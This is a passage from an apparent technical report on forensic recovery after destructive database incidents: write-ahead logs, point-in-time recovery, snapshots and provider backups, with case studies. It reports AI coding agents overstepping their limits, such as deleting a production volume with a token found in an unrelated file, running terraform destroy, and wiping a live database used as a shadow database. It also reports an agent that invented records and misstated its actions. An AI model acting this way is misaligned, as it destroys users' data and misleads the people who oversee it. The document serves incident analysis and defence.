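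The log refers to a dropped table by a file number. The live system tables no longer link that number to a name, but an older copy of the database usually does. Logical decoding does not report changes to the structure of the database, so it does not help with a drop. It does report TRUNCATE, with the table's name but not the deleted rows. MySQL's binary log contains the text of both DROP TABLE and TRUNCATE commands, even in row-based format, but not the rows they delete.

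A log would have helped in the Replit case, where it is still unclear whether a schema push, a test or something else emptied Lemkin's tables. A push that removed tables would have left records of file removals, while a test that used DELETE would have left a record for each row, though a test that used TRUNCATE would have been harder to distinguish from a push. Investigators could also have used the order of the records to check the agent's claim that the database was already empty when it ran the push.

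The log is useful mainly as a supplement to a backup when recovering the contents of a dropped table. It may still contain the insertion of every row if the table is young and nobody has deleted any log files, but for an old table those records are usually gone.

### Old row versions

PostgreSQL leaves old row versions in the table, which partly makes up for what its log omits. After transaction 751, the travel guide and the old version of the atlas are still on page 3, in the slots recorded in the log. Each dead version carries the number of the transaction that deleted or replaced it, so an administrator with a suitable tool for inspecting the page can match the old price of 80 to the agent's transaction.

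How long dead versions remain depends on how much else has changed. With the default settings, PostgreSQL automatically starts cleaning a table once its dead rows exceed 50 plus a fifth of its total rows. Two dead versions in a table of several thousand books could remain for weeks. The 640 orders from the earlier accident were well over the limit of 250 for a table of 1,000 rows. PostgreSQL checks about once a minute, so cleaning would probably have begun soon. An ordinary query can also clear dead versions from a crowded page before VACUUM runs. Both kinds of cleaning leave log records, so the log can show whether an old version is still worth looking for.

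A dropped or truncated table has no such leftovers.

### Recycled log files

PostgreSQL divides its log into files, normally of 16 MB each. After a checkpoint, crash recovery no longer needs the older files, and PostgreSQL renames them and writes new records over the old ones. By default, automatic checkpoints happen at least every five minutes while data is changing. A busy server can therefore recycle the file that records the agent's deletion within minutes, unless something such as a replication slot requires PostgreSQL to keep it. On a quiet server, the same file might remain for days. MySQL keeps its binary log files for 30 days by default.

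To keep the log for longer, an administrator can set up archiving, in which PostgreSQL copies each finished log file to separate storage. Because only complete files are copied, a transaction on a server with little traffic could take a long time to reach the archive, according to the PostgreSQL documentation. In the first hours after an accident at the bookshop, the only copy of the relevant records might be on the live server, so the owner should copy the log directory before doing anything else to the database.

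Archives can also have unnoticed gaps. PostgreSQL passes each log file to a command the administrator has chosen and relies on that command to report whether the copy succeeded. If the command does nothing but reports success, PostgreSQL recycles the files even though no copies exist. An agent with administrator access to the server itself, rather than just a database login, could also delete the log files along with everything else.

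### Tables exempt from logging

PostgreSQL does not log row changes in temporary tables, which last for one session, or in tables that their owner has declared unlogged, usually to speed up large imports. If an agent deletes rows from an unlogged table, the log may contain a commit record but no row changes. PostgreSQL also empties unlogged tables when it recovers from a crash, because it has no log from which to repair them. An owner who finds such a table empty after a crash could easily, and wrongly, blame an agent.

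PostgreSQL's lowest log level, `minimal`, leaves a less obvious gap in the record of ordinary tables. It logs no row information for a table in a transaction that creates or rewrites it, and TRUNCATE counts as a rewrite. An agent that truncates a table and refills it with invented records in one transaction could therefore leave neither the old rows nor the new ones in the log. In MySQL, a user with sufficient privileges can turn off binary logging for a single session. If a change is missing from the log, that is good evidence that it did not happen only if someone has checked these settings and confirmed that no log files are missing.

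### What the log settles

For an ordinary logged table, a complete log can show which changes committed and in what order. Records from overlapping transactions are often interleaved, but the positions of their commit records show which committed first. If the server's clock was wrong, the times in the commit records will be wrong too, but the order will still be correct.

The deletion of the bookshop's orders shows how much a write-ahead log can add to a backup. PostgreSQL's log would contain 2,140 delete records for a single transaction, 640 for *orders* and 1,500 for the table of books in each order, which would show that the agent's figure of 1,000 deleted orders was wrong. The employee's three deletions at 9 a.m. would appear under one or more earlier transactions, and the twelve refund marks that the 2 a.m. backup missed would appear as updates. With a backup and an unbroken log, the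 owner could rebuild the database as it was just before the agent's command.

In older versions of MySQL, including the widely used 8.0 and 8.4, the binary log would contain only the 640 deleted orders, because InnoDB carries out the linked deletions itself. An investigator would have to know about the rule linking the two tables to realise that another 1,500 rows had been deleted.

None of these logs records why the rows were deleted. PostgreSQL's log contains a command's effects but not its text, so a single DELETE with a badly chosen date would look much the same as a program that deleted 640 orders one by one in the same transaction. MySQL can also log the text of the original command, but only if an administrator has turned that option on. Neither log contains the user's prompt or the model's reasoning. Both also generally omit queries that only read data, so an investigator can't tell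 from the log whether the agent looked at the orders before it deleted them.

PostgreSQL's write-ahead log doesn't record which login ran a transaction either. The number 751 distinguishes the agent's transaction from the others, but linking it to the agent requires a statement or audit log that recorded who was connected at the time. If the agent and the shop's website used the same login, the login name alone wouldn't show which of them ran the transaction.

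## Point-in-time recovery and comparison with the live database

Point-in-time recovery combines a backup with the write-ahead log, because the log often lacks the contents of deleted rows and the backup doesn't include later changes. An administrator restores a base backup, which is a full copy of the database's files, and the database replays its log on top of that copy up to a chosen moment. This produces a working database as it was at that moment, so an investigator can query the deleted rows instead of piecing them together from log records.

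### Base backups

PostgreSQL can make a base backup while people are using the database. If the copying runs from 2:00 to 3:00, one table may date from 2:00 and another from 2:50, so the files together may not match any state the database was ever in. According to PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, replaying the log from that hour corrects the inconsistencies. The backup can't be restored without that part of the log, and replay can't stop before the copying ended. To see the database as it was at 2:30, an administrator has to start from an earlier backup.

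Many small sites back up their databases with pg_dump, which exports a database's contents. PostgreSQL can't replay its log on top of such an export, because the log records refer to locations in the original database files. If the bookshop's 2 a.m. backup was a pg_dump export, the owner could restore the 640 deleted orders as they were at 2 a.m., but couldn't replay any changes made to them between then and 11 a.m.

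Replay also applies to everything on the database server, so it cannot rewind just one table. The procedure in PostgreSQL's manual begins by stopping the live server and emptying its data directory. For an investigation, it is usually better to restore a copy to another machine and leave the live database running for comparison. Restoring to a separate directory on the same machine can still be dangerous. If the live server keeps some of its tables in a storage area elsewhere on the disk, replay can overwrite that area, according to PostgreSQL's documentation.

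Hosting companies differ in whether recovery overwrites the live database. Aptible, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, always recovers into a new database and leaves the original alone. Replit replaces the live production data with the earlier state, and its documentation warns that after a restore, the user can go further back but not forward. A Replit user who wants to compare the two states should therefore export the live data before restoring.

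### Choosing where the replay stops

If nobody sets a stopping point, PostgreSQL replays the log to its end and repeats the agent's deletion. An administrator can specify the stopping point as a time, a transaction ID, a log position or the name of a marker placed in the log beforehand.

Suppose a ferry company has a table called *bookings* with 12,000 rows. At 14:03:07 an agent commits transaction 8841, which deletes 1,800 bookings and alters 240 others. To get a side copy from just before this transaction, the administrator would use these settings:

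```
recovery_target_xid = '8841'
recovery_target_inclusive = off
```

With `recovery_target_inclusive` set to `off`, PostgreSQL stops just before the commit record of the agent's transaction, 8841. A transaction without a commit has no effect, so none of the agent's changes appear in the copy. *How PITR Works*, in the documentation for the PostgreSQL distribution Pigsty, describes the same rule for every other transaction unfinished at the stop. Changing the parameter to `on` includes the agent's transaction. PostgreSQL's documentation gives `on` as the default, so an administrator who enters the agent's transaction number without changing this parameter will get a copy that contains the damage.

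PostgreSQL numbers transactions when they start, but they can finish in a different order. If a customer's transaction 8839 committed two seconds after the agent's transaction 8841, it is in neither copy, despite its lower number. The copies from the exclusive and inclusive stops are useful to compare because they contain the same customer transactions and differ only by 8841.

A log position works in much the same way, provided it is the position of the commit record. A time is less precise. Commit records include fractions of a second, so if the agent's transaction committed at 14:03:07.4, a stop at 14:03:07 leaves it out, and a stop at 14:03:08 includes it along with anything customers committed within that second. Here the inclusive setting matters only if a transaction committed at exactly the time entered.

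PostgreSQL's manual nevertheless favors recovering to a time or named marker, on the grounds that no tool can accurately identify the right transaction number. This seems too pessimistic for this kind of accident. pg_waldump prints transaction numbers and commit times, so anyone who can read the log files can look for a commit at 14:03:07 with 1,800 deletions before it. Customers of hosted databases usually can't read those files, so they must recover to a time instead.

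By default, PostgreSQL pauses when it reaches the stop and accepts read-only queries. If the stop was too early, the administrator can shut the server down, set a later stop and let the replay continue. One restored base backup can therefore supply both versions of the table. The administrator stops before transaction 8841, exports *bookings*, moves the stop to just after 8841 and exports the table again. This order is necessary because the replay only runs forward.

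### Timelines

When a recovery finishes and the database starts accepting changes again, it begins a new history that doesn't include the agent's deletion of the bookings at 14:03:07. PostgreSQL calls each history a timeline and puts the timeline's number in the name of every log file, so that files from the new history don't overwrite files from the old one.

The original history therefore remains available after a bad restore, as long as nobody has deleted its files. If the ferry company restored its live server to 14:02 and later wanted the customers' afternoon changes back, it could start again from the base backup and replay the original timeline up to 14:40.

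By default, PostgreSQL follows the newest timeline in the archive, which can leave data out of the copy. Suppose the company reopened the restored database at 15:10 and then asked for a side copy as of 14:30. PostgreSQL would replay the original history up to the split at 14:02, switch to the new timeline, and stop there because that timeline's first transactions date from after 15:10. The copy would contain nothing from after 14:02. To avoid this, the administrator has to enter the number of the original timeline.

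PostgreSQL also writes a small history file for each new timeline, recording which timeline it branched from and when. If a person or an agent has already completed a recovery on the server, the history file will normally show it.

### How Neon reads old pages

Restoring a base backup requires copying the whole database, even if only one table is needed, and the replay takes additional time. Aptible warns that recovering a busy database of around 500 GB or more can take several hours or longer.

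Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, avoids the full copy by rebuilding only the pages that a query needs. It keeps the data in a storage service separate from the program that runs the queries. This service holds copies of each page from various times, along with log records of the changes between them. When a query needs a page as of a certain log position, the service finds the newest copy from that position or earlier, applies the page's log records up to that position, and returns the result.

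As Soto explains, a Neon branch, the kind of side copy behind Replit's previews, points to a moment in this history. If someone changes a row in the branch, Neon stores a new version of the page containing that row for the branch alone and still reads unchanged pages from the shared history. If eighty bookings fit on a page, the old *bookings* table takes up 150 pages, or about 1.2 MB, which an investigator could read quickly however large the rest of the database was.

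### Comparing the bookings table

By 14:40, when the ferry company notices the accident, its customers have added 35 bookings, cancelled 5 (which deletes their rows) and edited 12. The agent touched none of these bookings. The live table now has 10,230 rows. The administrator makes a "before" copy from just before the agent's transaction, with 12,000 rows, and an "after" copy from just after it, with 10,200. Customers are still using the live table, so the administrator exports it at 14:40 and uses that export for the comparison.

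With all three versions in a scratch database, a short query finds what the agent's transaction did:

```
SELECT * FROM bookings_before
EXCEPT
SELECT * FROM bookings_after;
```

The query returns every row of the before copy that has no identical row in the after copy, 2,040 in all. Looking up their booking numbers in the after copy divides them into 240 altered bookings, which are still there, and 1,800 deleted ones, which are not. The same method works for the other pairs:

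| Comparison | Missing rows | New rows | Changed rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copy with live table | 1,805 | 35 | 252 |
| Before copy with after copy | 1,800 | 0 | 240 |
| After copy with live table | 5 | 35 | 12 |

Comparing row counts would have understated the damage. The table had 12,000 rows and now has 10,230, which suggests that 1,770 bookings are gone, but 1,805 are gone and 35 new ones have been added. The count also doesn't reflect the 240 altered bookings. If the agent had added 1,770 invented bookings, as Replit's agent filled a database with invented people, the total would have returned to 12,000 and the count would not have revealed any loss.

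The before copy alone is much better than a count, but like the bookshop's 2 a.m. backup, it doesn't separate the agent's changes from other people's. If the company reversed every difference between it and the live database, five customers would get back bookings they had cancelled and twelve would lose their edits. Comparing the before copy with the after copy isolates the agent's changes, because transaction 8841 made every difference between the two. The after copy alone wouldn't be enough either, because it no longer contains the deleted bookings.

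In a real accident, customers may well have edited some of the same rows as the agent. If the agent changed a sailing date and the customer corrected the passenger's name at 14:20, the booking is different in the before copy, the after copy and the live table. Comparing all three shows that someone has to check the booking before restoring anything. Without the after copy, it would look like any other row that differs from the before copy. The after copy can also reveal changes that have since been reversed. If the agent set a fare to 0 and an employee put it back to 80, the before copy and the live table match, and only the after copy contains the wrong fare.

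This method works only if the agent did all its damage in one transaction. If the agent ran twenty transactions over ten minutes, customers would have made changes in between, and comparing copies from before and after that period would show their changes too. The administrator could then stop the replay just before and just after each of the agent's transactions, or use the log to find which transaction changed which row.

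The comparison also reveals differences only in the tables that are compared. A rule that deletes linked rows, like the one in the bookshop, can remove payments or passengers along with the bookings, so comparing every table is safest. Some differences will be trivial. Many tables have a column for the time of the last change, and a row may differ only in that column.

### Recovery windows

Old logs take up space, so providers keep them for a limited time. On Replit, a production database has a seven-day recovery window by default, and users can restore it to any second in that period. They can shorten the window to as little as six hours, switch it off, or extend it to 28 days on the more expensive plans.

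The oldest recoverable state gets later as time passes. With a six-hour window, the state from just before 14:03:07 becomes unrecoverable shortly after 20:03, so a manager who notices the loss at 20:00 has about three minutes to recover it. Changing subscription plans can also shorten the window, as when a Replit customer with a 28-day window moves to the Core plan and the window drops to seven days.

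Pigsty explains that the base backup determines the earliest recoverable point and the latest archived log determines the most recent one. If the log covers seven days but the oldest surviving backup is five days old, only the last five days are recoverable. The first two days of the log can't be used because there is no earlier backup to replay them on. For this reason, Aptible tells its customers to keep daily backups for more days than they keep the log.

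Damage older than the window is a more serious problem, and altered rows are more likely than deleted ones to go unnoticed for that long. Passengers whose bookings have vanished will soon complain, but a wrong sailing date may not be noticed until the passenger arrives at the port. By then every recoverable state may contain the error. A side copy from the start of the window would match the live table on those rows. This would show only that the rows hadn't changed within the window, but someone could easily mistake it for evidence that the agent had never altered them.

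An older periodic backup may still have the correct dates. Replit offers daily backups as a cheaper complement to point-in-time recovery. Each is a complete copy that does not depend on the recovery window, and customers on the higher plans can keep them for up to 28 days. A company with a seven-day window and 28 days of daily backups could trace a wrong date to the day it appeared, though not to a particular transaction.

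### Gaps in the archive

Replay needs every log file from the start of the base backup to the point where replay stops. PostgreSQL can't skip a missing file, so the files between a gap and the next base backup can't be used. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, switching the server to its lowest log level makes all earlier base backups unusable for point-in-time recovery.

If the administrator has set a stopping point and the log runs out before it, the server shuts down with a fatal error. Without a stopping point, recovery can end too early with no such error, because PostgreSQL treats the first missing file as the end of the log, and a "file not found" message is normal at the end of such a recovery. If the archive had a gap at 11:00, the database would start normally in its 11:00 state, and someone who found no afternoon bookings in it might blame the agent. If a log file is corrupted,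 PostgreSQL halts and does not start, and the administrator can run the recovery again with a stopping point before the corruption.

The newest part of the log is often missing from the archive simply because PostgreSQL archives only full files. The file containing the 14:03 transaction might still be open at 14:40. An administrator can close it early with the function `pg_switch_wal`, or configure the server to do so every minute. Aptible's archive is normally about five minutes behind, and the company warns that recovery to a more recent time may fail.

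A recovery can also fail when no data is missing. PostgreSQL detects that it has passed the target time only when it reads a transaction that committed later. If the agent's deletion was the last transaction of the night and the target is one minute after it, there is no later transaction to stop at, and the recovered database may not start. Aptible asks customers not to retry the recovery themselves in this case, because its support staff can adjust the target time without restoring the backup from scratch. The error does not mean that the data is gone, but an agent that saw it might well report that it was.

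### Choosing the wrong moment

The time has to be in the time zone that the provider uses. Replit's form uses the user's local time, while Aptible's uses UTC. In summer, New York is four hours behind UTC, so a New Yorker who typed 14:03 into Aptible's form would get a copy from 10:03 local time, four hours too early. Every booking that customers cancelled or edited in those four hours would look like part of the agent's damage.

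Stopping slightly too late is worse, because the copy then already contains the deletion. The administrator can first check a before copy by looking up a booking known to be missing from the live table. If the copy lacks it too, the stop was probably too late. With a side copy, such a mistake wastes only time. On a platform that restores in place, it can erase all the work customers have done since the chosen moment, as well as the live table needed for the comparison.

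A recovery point just before the known damage can also be too late if the agent had already caused other damage. An agent that deleted bookings at 14:03 may have altered others in a trial run at 13:50. A copy restored to just before the deletion would contain those alterations, as would the live database, so comparing the two would miss them.

### Periodic backups and the Claude Opus 5 case

If the ferry company had only a backup from 2 a.m. and no archived log, it would lose twelve hours of bookings and could not make an after copy.

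In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and the developer's backups restored only part of the data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the accident to 28 July. One of the reports it collects dates the accident to early August, which can't be right, because Antipov published an article about it on 30 July.

The database belonged to a personal website that compared various tools, and was hosted by Supabase, a provider of PostgreSQL databases. While reworking the comparison pages, the developer connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the structure and contents by itself. The data was gone within about ten minutes.

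The agent had run `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Older versions of the Prisma toolkit may need a shadow database for this. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, explains that a shadow database is a disposable second database in which Prisma replays the project's migrations, the files of commands that built the database's structure. Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking. It usually creates one automatically, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to enter an address, and the agent entered the address of the live database.

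Prisma then emptied it and began to rebuild its tables from an outdated folder of migrations. According to Antipov, the reset affected all 22 tables, and two of them, *BlogPost* and *ApiKey*, disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. This probably explains why descriptions of the damage vary. According to the AI Incident Database, Prisma dropped all 22 tables, while Madden writes that the developer found every table empty. If Prisma dropped everything and then recreated most of the tables without their rows, both descriptions are roughly right. A search of the agent's commands for DELETE or DROP might have found neither, since the command was nominally a comparison.

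The lost data included almost 130 tool entries, 21 comparison set-ups, and the site's users, reviews and likes. The agent wrote that it had to stop and check for possible damage, then announced that the database was destroyed. It seems to have been right about the live data, unlike Replit's agent. But in the message as Antipov quotes it, the agent did not say what could be restored.

Antipov reports that most of the information was recoverable, partly from backups and partly from data that survived elsewhere, but that the developer still had to rebuild parts of the site and refill the database. The AI Incident Database similarly records that most of the content was "later recovered or rebuilt". Rebuilding differs from recovery because a developer can replace a lost entry about a tool with a new one that may be as good, but can't recreate a review that someone else wrote.

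Nearly all of this comes from the developer's Reddit post. Madden's explanation of the shadow database independently supports the account of how it happened. Madden's post promotes a new version of Prisma that no longer uses shadow databases, but he had little reason to exaggerate how easily the company's older versions could erase a live database.

Antipov does not give the age of the backups or say whether the project had point-in-time recovery. The missing data may have been newer than the last backup, or the backups may never have covered every table. With an unbroken archived log, the developer could have restored a separate copy of the database as it was the second before Prisma emptied it, with all 22 tables and their rows.

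## Snapshots and backups, and why they can seem to be gone

Many databases, and nearly all folders of ordinary files, have no archived log to replay, so their owners depend on copies made at intervals. On rented storage, the provider usually makes and lists these copies. After a deletion, the list may be empty even though a copy still exists, or it may be full of copies that contain nothing useful. Both happened to customers of the hosting company Railway in the spring of 2026.

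### Snapshots, backups and replicas

A snapshot preserves the state of a disk, file system or database at one moment. It takes almost no time to make because the system leaves the existing data in place instead of copying it. A backup is a separate copy, so it takes much longer. Either can restore a file that someone deleted by mistake. But if the disk fails or someone deletes the whole volume, the snapshot is usually lost too, because it consists largely of the same stored blocks as the live data.

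In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of a $124 billion Australian fund. Replicas did not help, because they repeat deletions. The fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024).

Providers use "snapshot" and "backup" loosely. Railway's documentation page *Backups* describes the company's backups as incremental and copy-on-write, which makes them snapshots. Customers can restore them only into the same project and environment, so they can't use this feature to keep a copy elsewhere.

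### How copy-on-write works

ZFS, a file system common on storage servers, stores data in blocks and finds them through a tree of pointers that starts from a single root. Suppose the file *prices.csv* takes up four blocks, A, B, C and D.

1. At 10:00 an administrator takes a snapshot. ZFS keeps a reference to the root of the tree as it is at that moment, and copies none of the four blocks.
2. At 10:05 an agent changes a price in block B. ZFS leaves B alone and writes the new version, B2, to free space.
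3. ZFS writes new versions of all the pointers that lead to the changed block, up to a new root. The live file now consists of A, B2, C and D.
4. Without the snapshot, ZFS would now release B for reuse. But the 10:00 root still leads to B, so ZFS keeps it.
5. At 10:30 the agent deletes the file. ZFS releases B2, which belongs to no snapshot, and keeps the four original blocks.

The administrator can now open the snapshot as a read-only folder and copy out *prices.csv* as it was at 10:00, but the 10:05 version is gone.

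Deleting a file frees no space while a snapshot still references its blocks. An agent told to free space on a full disk could delete thousands of files, free almost nothing, and then delete the snapshots.

Some other systems copy a block's old contents to a reserved area before overwriting the block in place. The older type of snapshot in LVM, the Linux volume manager, works this way. If the reserved area fills up, the snapshot becomes unusable, so an agent that overwrites a lot of data can destroy the snapshot without touching it directly.

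### Comparing two snapshots

ZFS can list the differences between two snapshots of the same file system. If the administrator took another snapshot at 11:00, the command and its output might look like this:

```
zfs diff tank/site@10:00 tank/site@11:00

M   /tank/site/
-   /tank/site/prices.csv
+   /tank/site/sale.html
M   /tank/site/index.html
R   /tank/site/about.html -> /tank/site/about-old.html
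```

The letters and signs mean modified (M), removed (-), added (+) or renamed (R). ZFS can produce this list quickly even for a huge file system, provided little has changed, because it doesn't have to read every file. Each pointer to a block records the number of the batch of writes in which ZFS wrote that block. Changing a block means rewriting every pointer above it, so if a pointer is older than the 10:00 snapshot, nothing beneath it has changed since then and ZFS can skip that branch.

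The output lists files but not the changes inside them. For a database, it would show only that the file holding a table had changed. To find the changed rows, an investigator has to start a database from each snapshot and compare the tables.

Comparing the two snapshots won't show anything that was created and deleted between them. Suppose the agent wrote a script called *clean.sh* at 10:20, ran it and deleted it at 10:25. The output will list the folder as modified, because adding and removing a name changes its timestamps, but it won't list *clean.sh*. Similarly, if a customer placed an order at 10:10 and the agent deleted it at 10:40, the order is in neither snapshot, and someone who relied on them would conclude that it had never existed. A write-ahead log would contain both the insertion and the deletion. More frequent snapshots shorten these gaps but don't remove them.

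### Crash-consistent and application-consistent snapshots

A snapshot captures the disk but not the memory of the programs using it. If nobody prepares those programs beforehand, the snapshot is crash-consistent, meaning it contains what would have been on the disk after a power cut at that moment. A database can normally start from such a snapshot and repair itself from its write-ahead log, provided the data and the log come from the same instant. If they are on two volumes whose snapshots were taken a second apart, the database may fail to start, or start with damaged tables.

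Before taking an application-consistent snapshot, the backup software makes each program write its unsaved data to disk and briefly hold back further changes. This matters most for programs that have no log. If an editing program is halfway through saving a project when a crash-consistent snapshot is taken, the file in the snapshot may not open.

Crash recovery can also change what an investigator sees. The agent at the ferry company committed its deletion of 1,800 bookings at 14:03:07. A snapshot from 14:03:06 might already contain many of the deletion marks but not the commit record. A database started from that snapshot would ignore the marks and correctly show all 12,000 bookings. Starting the database also writes to its files, so the investigator should start it on a writable copy of the snapshot.

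### The catalogue and the stored bytes

A cloud provider's customers see only its catalogue of backups, so when a backup is missing from the catalogue, they can't tell whether it still exists.

Backup entries can move or disappear during normal use. When a Railway customer restores a backup, Railway creates a new volume and attaches it to the database in place of the old one. The new volume has copies of the backups up to the restored one. Newer backups stay with the old volume, which remains in the project, unattached. A company that restores its 3 May backup on 6 May would not find the backups of 4 and 5 May with its database. They would still exist, but an employee or agent that deleted the old volume because it looked unused could delete them too.

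### PocketOS: backups that looked deleted

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, it lost its production database and, as far as its founder, Crane, could tell, every recent backup. He described the loss the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the system, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume on Railway, which hosted the company's databases. The deletion required an API token, a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deletions. The agent's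 single `volumeDelete` request took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also called deleting a database volume the most destructive and irreversible action possible. Railway published the same request in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) and confirmed that its API had carried it out, so the evidence for the deletion doesn't depend on the agent's confession.

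Crane had good reasons to believe that the backups were gone. They were no longer available in Railway's dashboard, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He alerted the company's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

The newest backup Crane could use was three months old, so he restored that. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the records of Stripe, a payment processor. Some of his newer customers were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

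On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. He said that Cooper had stepped in as soon as he found out and restored it within 30 minutes, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Cooper also said it took 30 minutes, counting from when he and Crane connected. The claim that Cooper acted as soon as he found out seems to conflict with Crane's first post, which quotes a reply from Cooper on X that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Perhaps Cooper saw the complaint early but learned only later that the data was still missing. Either way, the data was restored about two days after the deletion.

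Abdelwahab explains that the backups seemed to be gone because the agent had used an old route into Railway's API that performed a cascading delete "on the model". The model is presumably Railway's record of the volume and everything belonging to it. Deleting the volume seems to have removed the entries for its backups, much as deleting an order in the bookshop automatically deleted its list of books. Data from which Railway could restore the database still existed.

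Railway also kept offsite "disaster backups" of customers' data, whether or not they had set up their own. Its documentation page on backups does not mention these, and still has the warning that wiping a volume deletes all backups. A customer who read the page carefully would have reached the same wrong conclusion as Crane.

The agent, the dashboard and the documentation therefore all indicated a permanent loss, and Crane was wrong to believe it even though he had checked more than one of them. Their agreement was weak evidence because none of them was based on an inspection of Railway's storage. The agent had confirmation only that its request had succeeded, the dashboard showed the catalogue, and the documentation described what customers could restore by themselves. In Lemkin's case, checking Replit's rollback feature was enough to show that the agent was wrong, but Crane could get the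 right answer only from someone with access to Railway's storage.

It is still unclear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab mentions both the customer's own backups and the disaster backups, and Cooper told ABC News that his team had restored "PocketOS' backups". According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), the recovery was apparently complete. Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data back, but neither source gives a count of the restored records.

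Early reports of the loss are still in circulation. The AI Incident Database holds a copy of Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), published before the recovery. The article reports that the newest recoverable snapshot was three months old and that rebuilding the records would take weeks.

### An AWS database and a snapshot missing from the console

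Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev had lost the database of a course platform for the online community DataTalks.Club, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, he blames himself for relying too much on his agent, Claude Code.

Grigorev managed his servers on Amazon Web Services (AWS) with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform lists the resources it has created in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer when he changed to a new one. The accident began when the agent ran Terraform without this file on the evening of 26 February 2026. The program treated the existing infrastructure as nonexistent and began to build everything again.

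Grigorev stopped it partway and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This command deletes everything listed in the state file, and at about 11 p.m. it deleted the database, the servers and the network they ran on.

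When Grigorev asked where the database was, the agent correctly answered that it had been deleted. He looked for the nightly snapshots in the AWS console and found none. A separate list of events in the console showed that AWS had made a backup at 2 a.m. as usual, but clicking on the event opened nothing.

The event proved that the snapshot had once existed but not that it still did. *rds snapshots*, a guide for engineers at the UK's Ministry of Justice, explains the empty list. AWS deletes automated snapshots along with the database they came from, so the guide recommends using manual snapshots. It also warns that the `InstanceCreateTime` field in the catalogue gives the time the original database was created, which someone in a hurry could easily mistake for the time the snapshot was taken.

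Around midnight, Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS answered about 40 minutes after he filed a new support request. It confirmed that a request from his account had deleted the database and all its snapshots, but it had also found a snapshot on its own side that he couldn't see. An internal team restored the snapshot 24 hours after the deletion, and it reappeared in his console. The database he rebuilt from it had 1,943,200 rows in its table of course answers.

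Grigorev does not explain why AWS still had a snapshot that its system had deleted on request, and his account doesn't suggest that AWS had promised to keep one. Other customers shouldn't count on a similar recovery. But both he and Crane recovered their data because they kept asking after the catalogue listed nothing. An owner in their position should contact the provider at once, give the identifiers of the deleted items and the time of the deletion, and ask it to stop any scheduled clean-up.

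### Listed backups with no rows in them

A catalogue can also list backups that fail to restore. A Railway customer, mycal2, reported such a case in *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a thread on Railway's support forum, though no agent seems to have been involved. The customer's database of dental practices was empty, but Railway's catalogue listed locked backups from 24 and 25 April 2026, each about 1.1 GB. Every attempt to restore one created a new volume that never attached to the database and disappeared after about 20 minutes.

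On 20 June Railway told the customer that its restore process was at fault and that both backups were fully intact. Five days later it withdrew this statement. Something had deleted the rows before the oldest backup was made, so all the backups were copies of an empty database. Railway had instead rebuilt the records of nine practices from the remains of deleted rows on the disk. The rebuilt records lacked some large fields, such as photo galleries.

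The size of the backups probably helped mislead everyone. A volume backup copies the database's files, which can stay large after their rows have been deleted. Only opening a backup could show whether it contained usable rows, and the fault in the restore process prevented that for weeks.

### The television series: a backup that failed

The story of the deleted television season, which Tom's Hardware and many other outlets carried in October 2026, came from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. Aftonbladet's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server that held the edited material for *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the whole project beyond recovery. In *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, Örn (2026) adds that the work had taken many hundreds of days. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" that day but said it knew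 nothing about an AI.

TV4 later investigated and found that a person had deleted the show by mistake, with no AI involved, and that the backup had failed. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the raw footage was intact, so only time had been lost. The premiere moved from 22 November to 2027 while editors recut every episode.

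The claim that an agent had deleted the season kept spreading after the denial. Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (2026) gives TV4's explanation of human error in the line under the headline, but the article itself still describes a deletion by an agent. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) had presented the claim as disputed from the first day.

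TV4's finding is better evidence than Aftonbladet's unnamed sources because it followed an investigation and came from a named executive. It isn't conclusive, since neither TV4 nor Mastiff seems to have published records from the server, and both might rather blame human error than an unsupervised agent. But an ordinary mistake combined with a failed backup is common enough, and the case probably doesn't belong among accidents with AI agents.

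In both versions, the edit was gone and nobody could restore it. Unlike at PocketOS, the pessimistic account of what could be recovered was correct. The raw footage survived, but the editors' choice and order of shots were lost.

### Soft deletes

A soft delete hides data immediately but removes it only after a waiting period. When the agent deleted PocketOS's volume, Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to the API and delayed the deletion of a volume's backups.

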